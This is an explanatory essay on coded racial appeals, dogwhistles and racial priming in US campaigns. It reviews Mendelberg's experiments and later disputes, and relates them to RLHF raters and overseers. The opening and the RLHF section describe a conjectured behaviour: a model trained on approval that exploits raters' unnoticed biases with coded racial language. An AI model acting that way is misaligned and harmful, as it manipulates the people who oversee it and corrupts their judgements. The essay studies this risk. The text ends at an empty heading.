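# Coded appeals and implicit priming as a hazard for human oversight of AI

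## What coded appeals, priming and human oversight mean

A coded appeal is a message with a second meaning or effect that the speaker can deny. The best-studied examples come from American election campaigns, where some messages stir white voters' attitudes about race while seeming to be about crime or welfare. Coded appeals are relevant to AI because many AI systems learn from people's judgements of their answers, and things people do not notice can sway those judgements. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell (2019) made the connection in passing in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, where they wrote that a system trained this way might exploit its judges' biases, for example by "learning to express policy arguments in coded racial language to sound more convincing".

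A system need not want to deceive anyone for this to happen. People pick the answers they prefer, and training makes the features of those answers more common. If arguments that hint at race win more often, such hints will become more common, whether or not anything inside the system corresponds to an idea of race or of the judge's state of mind. Irving and Askell argue that a system trained on human data may have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people call best, so it can mislead without lying. They gave the racial example half a sentence and ran no experiment on it. The example is a conjecture, and it relies on a body of political science in which some questions are disputed.

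### One advertisement, three versions

Most of the vocabulary comes from *The Race Card* (2001), by the political scientist Tali Mendelberg. A television advertisement against welfare spending can illustrate her terms.

If the narrator complains that black people on welfare are living off everyone else's taxes, the appeal is explicit. Under Mendelberg's definition, an explicit appeal uses racial nouns or adjectives (such as "blacks" or "racial") to endorse white prerogatives, express anti-black sentiment, represent a racial stereotype or portray a threat from African Americans. A news report that unemployment among black workers has fallen is not a racial appeal, because it uses a racial adjective for none of these purposes.

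Without the word "black" in the script, the narrator complains only about people on welfare, but the recipients on the screen are Black. This is an implicit appeal. It takes an apparently race-free position on an issue while alluding to a stereotype so incidentally that many viewers do not notice the allusion. Mendelberg thinks words alone can do this, but that it is hard to find words that have a clear racial association and still seem to have none.

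The third version keeps the script but shows white recipients. This is a counter-stereotypical message, which makes the same argument with the group cue reversed. Researchers need it because opposition to welfare isn't necessarily racial, and a viewer may object to the cost. If viewers respond differently to this film than to the one with Black recipients, the difference comes from the pictures, not the argument. Mendelberg reports that the anti-welfare message activated racial attitudes when it came with images of Black recipients but not when the recipients were white.

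Taking the people out of the film may not prevent priming. In *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, Jennifer Saul (2018) describes an experiment in which Nicholas Valentino and colleagues showed people versions of an advertisement that attacked "wasteful" government spending. Even when the pictures were of medical files and the Statue of Liberty, viewers' racial attitudes mattered more to their choice of candidate than they did among people who had watched a non-political advertisement. Talk of government spending was apparently enough to produce the effect. Reversing the cue did not always cancel it. Mendelberg noted in *Racial Priming Revived* (2008) that flattering images of Black people did so in that experiment, but unflattering images of white people did not.

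Mendelberg's scheme sorts messages by content, sometimes with odd results. A crudely stereotyped photograph counts as implicit because it is a photograph. In the 1983 race for mayor of Chicago, Bernard Epton ran against a Black opponent with a slogan that ended "Before it's too late". Many observers thought the slogan explicitly racial, but by her definition it was not, because it contains no racial word. Mendelberg admits that the scheme is imperfect but keeps it because it gives clear rules. Another advantage is that it does not depend on the speaker's intent, which she writes "is a cause, not a characteristic, of racial appeals". A paragraph from a language model can therefore count as an implicit appeal without anyone first having to settle whether the model intends anything.

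The norm of racial equality gives politicians a reason to prefer appeals that avoid racial words. Mendelberg uses this term for the shared rule that people should neither be racist nor appear racist, to others or to themselves. Saul accepts the idea but thinks the name is too generous to the public. In her view, the norm forbids slurs, claims of genetic inferiority and open support for legal discrimination, but allows many complaints about Black culture.

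### Codes for insiders and cues that work unnoticed

The everyday word for coded political speech is "dogwhistle". It goes back to 1988, when Richard Morin of the *Washington Post* wrote that respondents to opinion polls sometimes hear something in a question that the researchers do not. The word now covers two different things, and Saul's main contribution is to distinguish them.

An overt dogwhistle is a private message that its intended listeners knowingly decode. Saul uses the linguist Kimberly Witten's definition, in which the speaker designs an utterance to have two plausible readings, one meant for part of the audience and hidden from the rest. For example, in his 2003 State of the Union speech, George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness of the American people. Most listeners took this as filler, but many fundamentalist Christians recognized a familiar phrase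 for the power of Christ. *Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024), which also explains the distinction, gives cruder examples. Neo-Nazis write "88" for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, and anti-vaccination groups use carrot and pizza emojis for vaccines to evade content moderation.

A covert dogwhistle works on people who do not notice it, rather than on insiders who know the code. It leads them to apply an attitude they already hold to a question where they might not otherwise have applied it. The famous example is the "Willie Horton" advertising of the 1988 presidential campaign, which attacked a prison furlough scheme and showed a Black man's face without mentioning race. Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley showed the effect more plainly in a survey experiment with 290 white adults interviewed by telephone. They asked whether the government should spend money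 on prisons for "violent criminals" or on anti-poverty programmes. A randomly chosen part of the sample heard "violent inner city criminals" instead. People's racial attitudes were related to their answers only when the question included "inner city", in which case racial conservatives leaned towards prisons and racial liberals leaned away.

These two kinds of code need different detectors. Somebody always knows what an overt code means. Insiders can explain it, and so can outsiders who have learned it, so a well-informed reviewer or a good glossary may catch it. Some alarms will be false, since 88 may just be the year somebody left school. People will also disagree in good faith. An Oxford University Press piece describes a London mural of hook-nosed bankers that its writer thought was unmistakably antisemitic. Many of the writer's British friends had not seen it that way and remained sceptical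 after hearing the explanation.

*The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes codes by their sensitivity and specificity, terms also used in medical testing. In the usual sense of these terms, a sensitive code reaches most of its intended audience, and a specific code goes unnoticed by everyone else. The paper also gives dogwhistles an idealised life cycle. This makes sense, because each outsider who learns a code makes it less specific and less safe to use.

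On Saul's account, a covert cue stops influencing listeners once they become conscious of it, so asking people whether they noticed a cue is close to useless as a test of whether it worked on them. People it does not influence may still notice it. Saul wonders whether the racial liberals in the prison study had recognised "inner city" as a euphemism and reacted against it, though she says the cause is unclear. Hurwitz and Peffley used a more dependable method. They gave the cue to some people at random, withheld it from others, and checked whether prior attitudes predicted the answers better where the cue was present. This method can show that a cue influenced a group even when no member of the group could describe the influence. However, it requires measuring people's attitudes, which those collecting opinions don't ordinarily do.

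Both kinds of dogwhistle can also be unintentional. Saul defines an unintentional dogwhistle as the unwitting use of words or images that would be a dogwhistle if used on purpose, when it has the same effect as deliberate use. Her example is reporters who replayed the Horton advertisement in stories about negative campaigning, and so showed it to far more people than the original broadcast had reached. A language model that has learned "inner city" from newspapers could pass the phrase on in much the same way.

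### Whether the code is in the words

One view is that a phrase like "inner city" has a hidden racial meaning, and that finding coded speech only requires finding such phrases. The philosopher Jason Stanley holds a view of this sort. He argues that when news media repeatedly show urban Black people while talking about welfare, the association becomes part of what "welfare" means. The association is then hard to challenge because it enters the conversation as background, without anyone putting it forward for debate.

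In *Code words in political discourse* (2017), Justin Khoo argues that code words are not code for anything. His main evidence is that speakers can deny the supposedly coded content without contradicting themselves. They can't do this with background content that is part of a word's meaning. For example, a speaker who says that John stopped smoking, and then adds that John never smoked, has contradicted himself. If "inner city" carried the information that the residents are mostly Black, it would be contradictory to say that food stamps help many inner-city families, most of whom are white. That statement may be false, but it isn't contradictory, so race is not part of the phrase's meaning. Poverty and location are part of it, because it would be contradictory to say that most of these inner-city families are wealthy suburbanites.

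The racial effect, Khoo says, comes from an inference that the listener draws:

- The speaker says that a food stamp programme will mainly benefit people in the inner city.
- The listener already believes that the inner city is mostly home to poor African Americans.
- The listener concludes that the programme will mainly benefit poor African Americans.

The listener need not be aware of taking the last step. Someone who then opposes the programme because of its supposed beneficiaries can give a respectable reason, such as the cost of helping the urban poor, and may believe it. The speaker need not be aware of the inference either. Khoo imagines a politician who doesn't know who lives in inner cities or what others believe about who lives there, and whose listeners still draw the inference.

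If Khoo is right, a detector of coded appeals needs information about what the audience believes, not just the text. The same paragraph could be coded for an American reader but not for a Kenyan reader who has never formed a view about the residents of American inner cities. Wording still matters somewhat, because people do not apply all their beliefs all the time. Khoo allows that a listener might think of Black residents on hearing "inner city" but not on hearing "densely populated, high crime, urban areas", even if the two expressions pick out the same places. A tester could therefore reword the suspect phrase and see whether opinions shift, although a null result would be hard to interpret, since the new wording might prompt the same inference.

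In *How dogwhistles work* (2018), the linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready describe a dogwhistle as an expression that sends one message to an outgroup and another, often taboo, message to an ingroup. They ask how some hearers recover the second message when others don't. On their account, the choice of words signals a persona, meaning the kind of person who is speaking. Insiders recognise the persona and infer from it what the speaker means. For example, when a politician attacks the "cosmopolitan elite", most people hear a complaint about the worldly rich, but a listener who recognises the way antisemites talk may hear a complaint about Jews.

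This again shifts the relevant evidence, from the audience's beliefs to the speaker's associations. To recognize the code, a reviewer has to know who else talks this way and what else the speaker has said, and seeing one message at a time shows neither. The account fits overt dogwhistles much better than covert ones. It is also a little awkward to apply to AI systems, since a chatbot belongs to no faction, though readers could presumably still take its phrasing as a sign that it is on their side.

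The accounts overlap more than their authors' disagreements suggest. Khoo notes that a listener's beliefs may concern the word itself rather than its subject. A listener who hears "wonder-working power" may conclude that the speaker is a Christian, just as a listener may conclude from an accent that someone comes from the South. Such a conclusion about the speaker is close to the idea of a persona. Quaranto, in *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them*, accordingly classifies Khoo's theory as pragmatics, the study of what listeners work out beyond the meanings of the words.

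Khoo and Saul are harder to reconcile. Khoo thinks the listener forms a new belief about who will benefit, whereas Saul thinks a covert dogwhistle makes an old attitude more active without adding any particular belief. An interviewer could check for the belief Khoo describes by asking afterwards who the programme is for, but if Saul is right there may be nothing to ask about, and only the comparison between groups will show the effect. The prison experiment doesn't decide between them. Saul points out that it does count against Stanley, because if "inner city" carried a fixed insult, the phrase should not have made racial liberals less keen on prisons.

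### What "priming" means here

In political science, priming means a change in how much a consideration weighs in someone's judgement. The idea became prominent through research on television news. *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982) reports two experiments in which problems that featured prominently in the evening news counted for more when viewers rated the president's performance. The broadcasts could have this effect without changing anyone's opinion of how the president was handling those problems.

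Racial priming is the same thing with racial attitudes as the consideration. Researchers often measure those attitudes as racial resentment, a survey scale of agreement or disagreement with statements such as that Black Americans would be as well off as whites if they only tried harder. The definition is easier to see in a simple equation of the kind that analysts fit to such experiments:

support = a + b·R + c·M + d·(R × M)

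Here R is a person's racial resentment, and M is 1 for people who saw the message and 0 for those who did not. The term c is ordinary persuasion, which moves everyone by the same amount. The term d is racial priming, the extra weight that resentment carries among people who saw the message. A cue that pushes resentful people one way and everyone else the other, as "inner city" did in the prison question, can have a large d without changing the average answer, so measuring only the average would miss its effect.

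Subliminal priming uses cues shown too briefly for people to report having seen them. Mendelberg describes experiments in which psychologists flash the word "black" or "white" on a screen in this way, then ask the subjects whether strings of letters are real words. After "black", people recognise negative stereotypical words faster than positive ones. In an implicit appeal, by contrast, viewers can see the picture clearly but don't notice that it has anything to do with race or with their own response. *A Tale of Two Cues* (Palmer, 2011) treated subliminal and implicit appeals as separate cues, and found in two experiments that the effect of racial primes depended on how readily stereotypes came to a person's mind and on the person's own race. Subliminal priming hardly arises in written answers from an AI system, since readers can look at every word for as long as they like.

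Priming got its bad name from studies in which an incidental word or object is supposed to change unrelated behaviour. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that students walked down a corridor more slowly after unscrambling sentences containing words associated with old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the procedure in 2012, timing the walk with infrared sensors, and found no slowing. Several other well-known findings of this type have also failed to replicate. The claim about racial priming is less surprising: a message about welfare affects which existing attitudes people use to judge welfare. The failed replications therefore do not refute it. They are still a reason for caution, because both kinds of study come from the same tradition of small experiments on influences outside awareness, and Mendelberg draws on that wider psychological literature for support. She grants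 that the cues and responses in that literature are often far removed from political decisions.

### Learning from approval, and who does the overseeing

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a way of training an AI system on people's judgements when no one can write down exact rules for a good answer. The system produces two or more answers to the same request, and a person, the rater, says which is better. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. In the usual set-up, a larger gap between two scores means a higher predicted probability that a rater would choose the higher-scoring answer. The developers then adjust the original system so that its answers score well, mostly using the reward model in place of raters because people are slow and expensive. A comparison normally records which answer the rater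 preferred but not why, so the training data look the same whether a rater preferred an argument about welfare because it was clear or because it touched a resentment the rater was not aware of.

Raters are therefore the most direct overseers of such a system. An overseer here is any person or program whose judgement affects how the system is trained or whether people get to use it. Evaluators, who test a trained model, are also overseers. They often use questions designed to bring out a particular fault, and unlike raters they can run the same question with and without a suspect phrase. The judges in debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner, are overseers too.

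Automated classifiers also label text, for example as hateful or misleading, at a scale that people cannot match. They can store far more slang and number codes than any one rater knows, which should help with overt dogwhistles. This may not help with covert ones, because a classifier usually learns from examples that people have labelled. If those people mistook a covert dogwhistle for an ordinary argument about government spending, the classifier learns to label it as one.

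## How an implicit racial appeal works on voters

People under the influence of a covert cue are badly placed to label it, because on Mendelberg's theory the cue works only while they don't notice what it is. Her theory starts with a conflict inside the voter. Most white Americans sincerely want to live up to the norm of equality. Many of the same people resent Black Americans' claims on public money, or hold stereotypes about them concerning work, violence and sex. Someone can hold both sets of attitudes for years without having to choose between them. A campaign message can affect which of them the person applies to a particular decision, and it does so in five steps:

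1. The message is about crime or welfare and, seemingly by coincidence, contains a picture or phrase that the voter associates with Black people.
2. This cue makes the voter's racial resentment more accessible, meaning that it comes to mind more readily.
3. The voter takes in the cue but does not recognise the message as racial.
4. Since nothing seems to be about race, the voter does not apply the norm of equality.
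5. The resentment then counts for more in the voter's opinion of the policy or candidate, and the voter puts that opinion down to worries about crime or cost.

An explicit message fails at the third step. A voter who hears a candidate complain about "black criminals" recognises the complaint as racial, rejects it, and watches their own reactions more closely. Mendelberg calls this self-censorship. Some people do it because they believe in equality and others because they fear disapproval. She thinks it happens even when a decision is confidential, because people want to think well of themselves as well as look good to others.

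An implicit appeal draws on resentment that voters already have. Mendelberg thinks campaigns rarely change how people feel about race, and she quotes Robert Huckfeldt and Carol Kohfeld on Chicago, which elected its first Black mayor in a bitter election in 1983. They thought the city probably didn't have significantly fewer racists during its 1979 mayoral election, but that conditions in 1983 brought out far more animosity.

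In this theory, whether a hint works better than plain speech depends on the prevailing norm. Where the norm favours inequality, white voters expect a candidate to prove his commitment to it, and a hint is not enough proof. In the late 1950s J. Lindsay Almond of Virginia, like most Southern candidates for governor, promised to "fight relentlessly to prevent amalgamation of races". On Mendelberg's account, candidates turned to implicit appeals because the norm changed to favour equality, so explicit appeals could become useful again if that norm weakened.

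Mendelberg's theory depends heavily on a comparison between implicit and explicit versions of the same message. Showing that some politicians use code would not be enough, because they could have a simpler reason for using it. A Republican candidate needs the votes of both racial conservatives and moderates, so he sends the conservatives a message that the moderates will miss. Mendelberg agrees that parties are under this pressure, but she thinks it does not explain two of her findings. If hiding the message from moderates were the only purpose, resentful voters should like an explicit appeal at least as much as an implicit one, and she reports that they do not. Democrats should also lose whenever race comes up, but she finds that they gain by pointing out the racial meaning of a Republican message.

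### The Horton campaign

Mendelberg's main case is the 1988 presidential election. Willie Horton, a Black man serving a life sentence for murder in Massachusetts, escaped while on a weekend pass from prison, attacked a white couple in their home, and raped the woman. George Bush, the Republican candidate, told the story repeatedly and blamed his opponent, Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts. Bush's prospects improved sharply in June, when he first mentioned Horton, and he pulled well ahead in October, when the story was most prominent.

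According to Mendelberg, nobody described the Horton story as racial for 19 of the campaign's 22 weeks. Bush and his aides talked about criminal justice. She found no mention of race by Dukakis or his running mate, or in any of the hundreds of editorials, articles and television reports she examined, although many of them carried a menacing photograph of Horton. Then, on 21 October, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson accused the Bush campaign of playing on white fears that Black men rape white women. Bush's side denied it, and most journalists who considered the charge decided it was untrue. Soon afterwards Bush's ratings began to fall steeply, though he still won the election.

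Mendelberg thinks the timing suggests that the message lost much of its power once people noticed its racial meaning. But one campaign cannot establish that. We cannot know how the last eighteen days would have gone without Jackson's accusation, and both sides were making other speeches and running other advertisements in that time. The ratings also show only how many people favoured Bush, while the theory concerns how much racial resentment affected their choice. Bush could have lost ground because resentful voters began to censor themselves, or because voters with little resentment took offence.

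Mendelberg's two accounts differ on how prominent the argument about race was. Her book says that race pervaded coverage of the campaign after Jackson spoke. Four years earlier, *Executing Hortons* (Mendelberg 1997) described the quarrel over the Horton advertisement as brief, late and mostly not about race, and said that journalists mostly did not seriously consider the racial charge. If the earlier description is right, a steep fall in Bush's support is harder to attribute to people noticing the racial message.

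Surveys taken during the campaign can at least measure how closely voters' racial attitudes were tied to their choice of candidate. For her book, Mendelberg used interviews with 900 white respondents to the 1988 National Election Study, a large academic survey, and compared people interviewed before and after the Horton story became openly racial. Racial resentment was more closely tied to candidate choice in the implicit phase. But an interview date shows only what was in the news that week, and the respondent may not have seen it. Mendelberg had raised this objection herself in 1997 to a similar analysis by Donald Kinder and colleagues, who found that prejudice mattered more to the vote the longer people had been exposed to the campaign. She added that Horton was only one of many messages voters were hearing, and that a general shift towards conservatism could have moved politicians and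 voters at the same time.

### Measuring a change in weight

Mendelberg dealt with these problems by randomly assigning who saw the Horton story. In the spring of 1992 she recruited 77 white students at the University of Michigan, most of whom had been too young to follow the campaign. Some watched a real network news report on Horton, which lasted about three minutes and was shown between two other reports. The rest watched a report on pollution in Boston Harbor that also criticised Dukakis. All the students then answered questions about politics.

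The students came from the most and least prejudiced tenths of a large class. The class was rather liberal, so the "prejudiced" students were only about as prejudiced as the middle of the national population. She had measured their prejudice several weeks earlier so that questions about race would not be fresh in their minds when they watched the news. She told them the study was about whether news reports focus on the substance of politics or on who is winning.

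Her analysis uses the priming equation, in which b is the usual weight of resentment, c is ordinary persuasion and d is racial priming. The outcome here is opposition to policies such as affirmative action, on a scale from 0 to 1. Resentment (in this study a closely related measure, the modern racism scale) is 0 for the less prejudiced students and 1 for the more prejudiced. The message is 0 for Boston Harbor and 1 for Horton. Mendelberg estimated b at 0.25 and d at 0.15, with c close to zero. To see what these numbers mean, suppose that a, the score of a less prejudiced student who watched the pollution report, is 0.30. That figure is invented, and the estimates then give these scores:

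| | Boston Harbor report | Horton report |
|---|---|---|
| Less prejudiced students | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| More prejudiced students | 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 | 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.70 |
| Gap between them | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The priming effect, d, is the increase in the gap from 0.25 to 0.40, which is 0.15. If the Horton report had instead persuaded everybody to be 0.10 more opposed, the values in the right-hand column would be 0.40 and 0.65. Opinion would have moved, but the gap would still be 0.25, so there would be no priming.

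The change among students whose prejudice score is 0, c, was about zero, so the gap widened because the more prejudiced students moved. A positive d alone would not show this, because d would also have been positive if the Horton report had disgusted less prejudiced students and moved them in a liberal direction.

Bush's defenders argued that the Horton story was about crime and that its racial side was incidental. Mendelberg tested this by replacing prejudice with concern about crime in the equation. If the defenders were right, the Horton report should have made students who worried about crime take a tougher line on it. It did not, nor did it make students rate crime as a more important problem. It did make prejudice count for more in their views on welfare, though neither that report nor the pollution report was about welfare.

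With only 77 people, though, all these estimates are rough. The figure of 0.15 has a standard error of 0.08, so the data are compatible with anything from no priming to about 0.30. The crime estimates are much rougher, with standard errors between 0.24 and 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the study could have missed a sizeable effect on people worried about crime. Mendelberg called her conclusion tentative and acknowledged that she might have measured concern about crime badly.

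### Separating the picture from the argument

The Horton experiment has another limitation. The two groups saw different faces and heard different arguments, one about lenient prisons and the other about dirty water. The prison argument could have caused some of the extra weight on prejudice. Mendelberg pointed out that a version of the report without Horton's picture would have identified the cause more precisely, but she preferred real news broadcasts because they were closer to what voters had watched.

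Removing the picture is an imperfect solution. Franklin Gilliam and Shanto Iyengar showed a crime report to 2,331 Los Angeles residents, in an experiment Mendelberg describes in her 2008 review. Some viewers saw a photograph of a Black suspect, some saw a white suspect, and some saw no suspect. Nearly half of the people who saw no suspect later remembered a Black one, and the group's opinions were similar to those of people who had seen a Black suspect. Apparently viewers fill in the missing face from what they expect of crime news, and showing a white face prevents this.

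This is why a counter-stereotypical version, which keeps the script but shows white people, is a useful control. Suppose that the effect of resentment on opinion grows by 0.30 after a film with Black welfare recipients, and by 0.10 after the same film with white recipients. The race of the people shown then accounts for 0.20 of the increase, and the other 0.10 has some other cause, such as something in the argument itself.

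If years of news coverage have linked the word "welfare" to Black people in viewers' minds, the script will prime some racial resentment whatever the pictures show. Subtracting the effect of the white version then removes that priming along with the effect of the policy argument, so the 0.20 understates how much the whole message primes race. The control isolates the effect of the picture well, but it can't rule out racial priming by the words.

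For her welfare experiment in 1993, Mendelberg visited 251 randomly chosen white residents of Ann Arbor and Ypsilanti, Michigan, and showed them television news about a candidate who attacked welfare. She had prepared implicit, explicit and counter-stereotypical versions. Racial resentment had its strongest effect on opinion among viewers of the implicit version. That version also primed racial attitudes much more than general conservatism, which is evidence against the idea that viewers were responding only to a conservative argument.

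The study was more realistic than most laboratory work because it showed the films to a random sample of adults in their own homes. But Mendelberg left out the group that saw no appeal about welfare because, she explains, random assignment to it had failed and its members differed from the other participants in several demographic respects. Among the remaining groups, resentment mattered more after the implicit version than after the others. Without the missing group, it is unclear how much of this difference arose because the implicit version raised the weight of resentment and how much because the other versions lowered it. The residents of these two university towns also scored low on resentment compared with the country as a whole. Gregory Huber and John Lapinski later tried a similar comparison on a far larger national sample and did not find the effect.

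### Whether racial ideas come to mind

The experiments described so far infer from people's opinions that resentment became more accessible. During the 2000 presidential campaign, Nicholas Valentino, Vincent Hutchings and Ismail White looked for more direct evidence, in the study of "wasteful" government spending that Saul discusses. They recruited 346 adults who were not students, 293 of them white, and made a thirty-second advertisement for George W. Bush. One group saw no political advertisement. The others saw one of five versions with the same script:

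- Neutral pictures.
- Black people during the complaints about waste and white people during the promises.
- Black people during the complaints, with no white people in the film.
- Black people in a flattering role.
- White people in an unflattering role.

The version of the advertisement with Black people in the unflattering role and no white people is the closest to Mendelberg's implicit message, and it primed resentment the most. Mendelberg reports that resentment had no significant effect on candidate choice among people who saw no advertisement, but a 62-point effect among people who saw this one. The advertisement did not similarly increase the weight of attitudes unrelated to race. The sample leaned towards the Democrats, who might have been expected to resist a Bush advertisement.

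An effect that large deserves some suspicion. If the six groups were about equal in size, each had fewer than sixty people, too few for a precise estimate of how strongly resentment affects a vote. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, especially since Valentino, Hutchings and Michael Traugott found a similar pattern in home interviews with 314 people in the Detroit area.

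To test accessibility directly, the researchers timed how quickly people responded to words connected with race, such as "black". People respond faster to a word when the idea behind it is already active. Racial words were more accessible after the unflattering version with only Black people than in the group that saw no advertisement. Accessibility was next highest after the version contrasting Black and white people, then after the one with neutral pictures. This is good evidence for the second step of Mendelberg's theory, in which the cue brings racial attitudes closer to mind.

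A fast response to "black" is little evidence of the third step, in which the voter fails to notice that the message is racial. A viewer who saw through the advertisement and disliked it would also have race in mind, and might respond just as fast. An explicit message should make racial ideas accessible too. The theory distinguishes the two kinds of message by whether the voter then applies the norm of equality, so it also needs evidence about the norm.

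### Whether the norm holds people back

Mendelberg looked for that evidence in a second experiment in 1995, with 228 randomly chosen white residents of New Jersey. Like the Michigan participants, they watched campaign news about welfare, but she also gave them false feedback that they either conformed to the norm of equality or violated it. If the norm restrains people, feeling that they have broken it should affect how far they act on their resentment.

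Resentment had almost no effect on people's choice of candidate when the candidate made no racial appeal, but a considerable effect when he did. This time the study had a usable comparison group that saw no racial appeal, and the sample's level of resentment was closer to the national average. Mendelberg also reports that people's feelings about the norm and their perception of the message as racial could each weaken the effect of an appeal. This tests the theory's central claim more directly than a difference in opinions alone, because she changed participants' relation to the norm herself instead of assuming that an explicit message would change it.

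An experiment by Nayda Terkildsen is consistent with this. Terkildsen gave 409 people from a Kentucky jury pool a newspaper story about an invented candidate for governor, with his photograph altered to show him as either white, a light-skinned Black man or a dark-skinned Black man. Prejudice had its strongest effect on opinions of the light-skinned man. Mendelberg's explanation is that dark skin made race conspicuous, so people censored themselves.

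Terkildsen's results on self-monitoring, which here means how much people care about social norms, make this explanation more convincing. People who cared a lot showed no sign of prejudice when judging the dark-skinned candidate, while those who cared less showed more prejudice towards him than towards the light-skinned candidate. If dark skin had been a weaker cue, both groups should have shown less prejudice towards him. The difference between them suggests that some people held back because of a norm.

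Neither experiment shows that participants were unaware of their own reactions. People may notice a racial cue and feel uneasy, but still find it subtle enough to act on without embarrassment, which would produce much the same results as unawareness. The difference matters to anyone who collects judgements from people, because only raters who noticed the cue could report it if asked in the right way.

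### When two words are enough

An implicit racial appeal can work without pictures. In Hurwitz and Peffley's telephone survey, the words "inner city" were enough to connect opinions about prisons with racial attitudes, specifically stereotypes of Black people and beliefs about how fairly society treats them. Mendelberg reports that once the question contained those words, these attitudes became better predictors of people's answers than party, ideology, education or fear of crime.

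One strength of the design is that it had no speaker to like or dislike and no film to interpret. Another is that the sample was national. But it has no counterpart to the white face in Mendelberg's films. "Inner city" also brings to mind poverty, crowding and a particular sort of crime, and the comparison can't completely separate these from race. Racial attitudes did gain more influence than general views on crime and fairness, which points to race.

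The speaker in such cases need not be hostile to Black people. *When Race Matters and When It Doesn't* (White 2007) tested articles in which an invented Democratic congressman argued for helping the poor. The study included Black respondents, whom most earlier studies had left out. White reasoned that the norm of equality should make white people wary of acting on their resentment, but that it gives Black people no reason to be wary of supporting their own group. He therefore expected explicit wording to work on Black readers but not on white ones.

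He ran his first experiment in the weeks before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with 133 Black and 101 white participants. In one version of the article, the congressman opposed the war because most of the soldiers at risk would come from "poor, Black and Hispanic families". In another, he called for a war on poverty and poor healthcare instead, without mentioning race. In a third, he objected that the United States lacked United Nations support. A control group read about floppy disks.

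Among white participants, only the article about poverty made coldness towards Black people a strong predictor of support for the war. Among those who read it, the coldest scored 0.80 higher on support than the least cold, on a scale from 0 to 1. General views on using military force predicted support in the control group, but not among these readers. Among Black participants, the article about poverty had no effect, but the article about Black soldiers made those who felt most closely tied to other Black people much less supportive of the war.

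The three articles gave different reasons for opposing the war, so a reader who disliked spending on the poor might have reacted to the proposal rather than to any hint of race. White removed most of this problem in a second experiment, in 2006, with 160 Black and 181 white participants. The congressman now opposed cuts to food stamps and other welfare programmes, and the articles differed only in whom he said the cuts would hurt. The numbers below are the change in support for food stamps from people with the lowest score on each attitude to people with the highest, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

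| Families named in the article | White participants: effect of stereotyping Black people | Black participants: effect of identifying with Black people |
|---|---|---|
| None (an article about a broken vase) | 0.28 | −0.30 |
| Black or African-American | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Inner-city | −0.54 | −0.27 |
| Poor | −0.13 | 0.15 |
| Working American | 0.08 | −0.01 |

The term "inner-city" made white participants with strong stereotypes less supportive of food stamps, even though the congressman was defending the programme. Openly naming Black families did not have this effect. Among Black participants, by contrast, naming Black families made group identification increase support for food stamps, while "inner-city" left the effect of group identification almost the same as in the control group. "Poor" had a small effect on Black participants and no clear effect on white ones, so mentioning poverty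 alone apparently does not work as a racial cue for everybody.

If the two groups do respond this differently, which wording is dangerous depends on the racial make-up of the audience. A team that tested AI answers only on Black raters might find that "inner-city" had no effect on their racial thinking, and miss its effect on white readers. Pooling both groups' responses could also hide the effect, because the Black raters' lack of reaction would dilute the white raters' reaction.

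White suspected that "inner-city" failed to appeal to Black readers' sense of common interest because it made them think of crime, and so of people they wanted to keep their distance from. When he asked participants to name the country's three most important problems, 37% of Black participants who had read about inner-city families mentioned crime, compared with 19% in the control group. After reading that article, Black participants who both identified strongly with their group and worried about crime supported food stamps the least. A cue can therefore affect members of the group it refers to, though not in the same way as it affects outsiders. White used the same timing method as in the advertising study, but found no evidence that these reactions depended on how readily racial ideas came to mind.

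These experiments give better evidence that audiences differ than of how much they differ. Each article in the food stamp study had between 30 and 39 readers of each race, and the figure of 0.80 in the Iraq study is based on 24 white participants. White also measured racial attitudes after people had read the articles, so an article could have altered the answers he used to predict opinion. Among Black participants who read about Black families, he found that conservatives were more favourable to food stamps than liberals were, which makes little sense on any theory. When a study tests many attitudes and articles on so few readers, a few results like that will turn up by chance.

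## The dispute over whether implicit appeals outperform explicit ones

Mendelberg's experiments had at most a few hundred participants each. In *The "Race Card" Revisited*, Huber and Lapinski (2006) tested her theory on more than 6,300 people in two randomised experiments. The participants belonged to a national panel run by the survey company Knowledge Networks. They watched advertisements at home through WebTV, a device that connected a television to the internet.

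Experiment A compared three advertisements. The implicit one attacked welfare and showed a Black woman receiving it. The explicit one paired the same picture with the complaint that "too many welfare recipients, especially blacks, take advantage of our tax dollars". The third covered another topic and had no racial content. Experiment B reused the implicit and explicit advertisements and added two versions showing a white woman. One was a counter-stereotypical version, and the other paired her picture with the narrator's complaint about Black people. This last version checked whether participants could hear the narrator, since those who could should have reacted to it much as they did to the explicit version.

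Participants answered questions about their racial attitudes just before the advertisement and gave their opinions on four policy areas after it. Racial resentment was about as strongly related to those opinions after the implicit version as after the explicit one. Mendelberg points out that no racial message had a statistically significant effect in the main table of results, so neither version clearly did more than an advertisement with no racial content.

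People did object more to the explicit version, as one would expect from the norm of equality. For a system trained on approval, this may matter more than the null result. If a hint and an open complaint prime resentment in raters equally well, but raters mark down the open complaint, training would favour the hint. The hazard that Irving and Askell describe therefore doesn't require implicit appeals to be stronger than explicit ones. It does require them to have some effect, and this study gives little evidence that they do.

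Huber and Lapinski attribute their result to differences in education. Mendelberg's theory depends on voters who don't already apply their racial attitudes to welfare and who would also recoil from an explicit appeal. Huber and Lapinski think these two traits belong to different people. In their account, educated people recoil from explicit appeals but already use their racial attitudes when judging policy, so an implicit appeal adds nothing. Less educated people do respond to appeals, but explicit ones work just as well on them as implicit ones. The Society Pages, a sociology website, quotes their later article as saying that for these citizens explicit appeals "do not generate the egalitarian counter-reaction that inhibits racial priming".

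The data behind this explanation are thin. Mendelberg notes that the racial messages had no significant effect on less educated participants either. She cites work by Christopher Federico in which a racial cue prompted stronger racial associations among better educated people, the opposite of what Huber and Lapinski's account suggests. She also found that some of their equations allowed the effect of resentment to vary with education but left out education's own effect on opinion. An ordinary difference of opinion between graduates and non-graduates can then look like a difference in how much resentment matters to them.

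### Whether participants saw the advertisements

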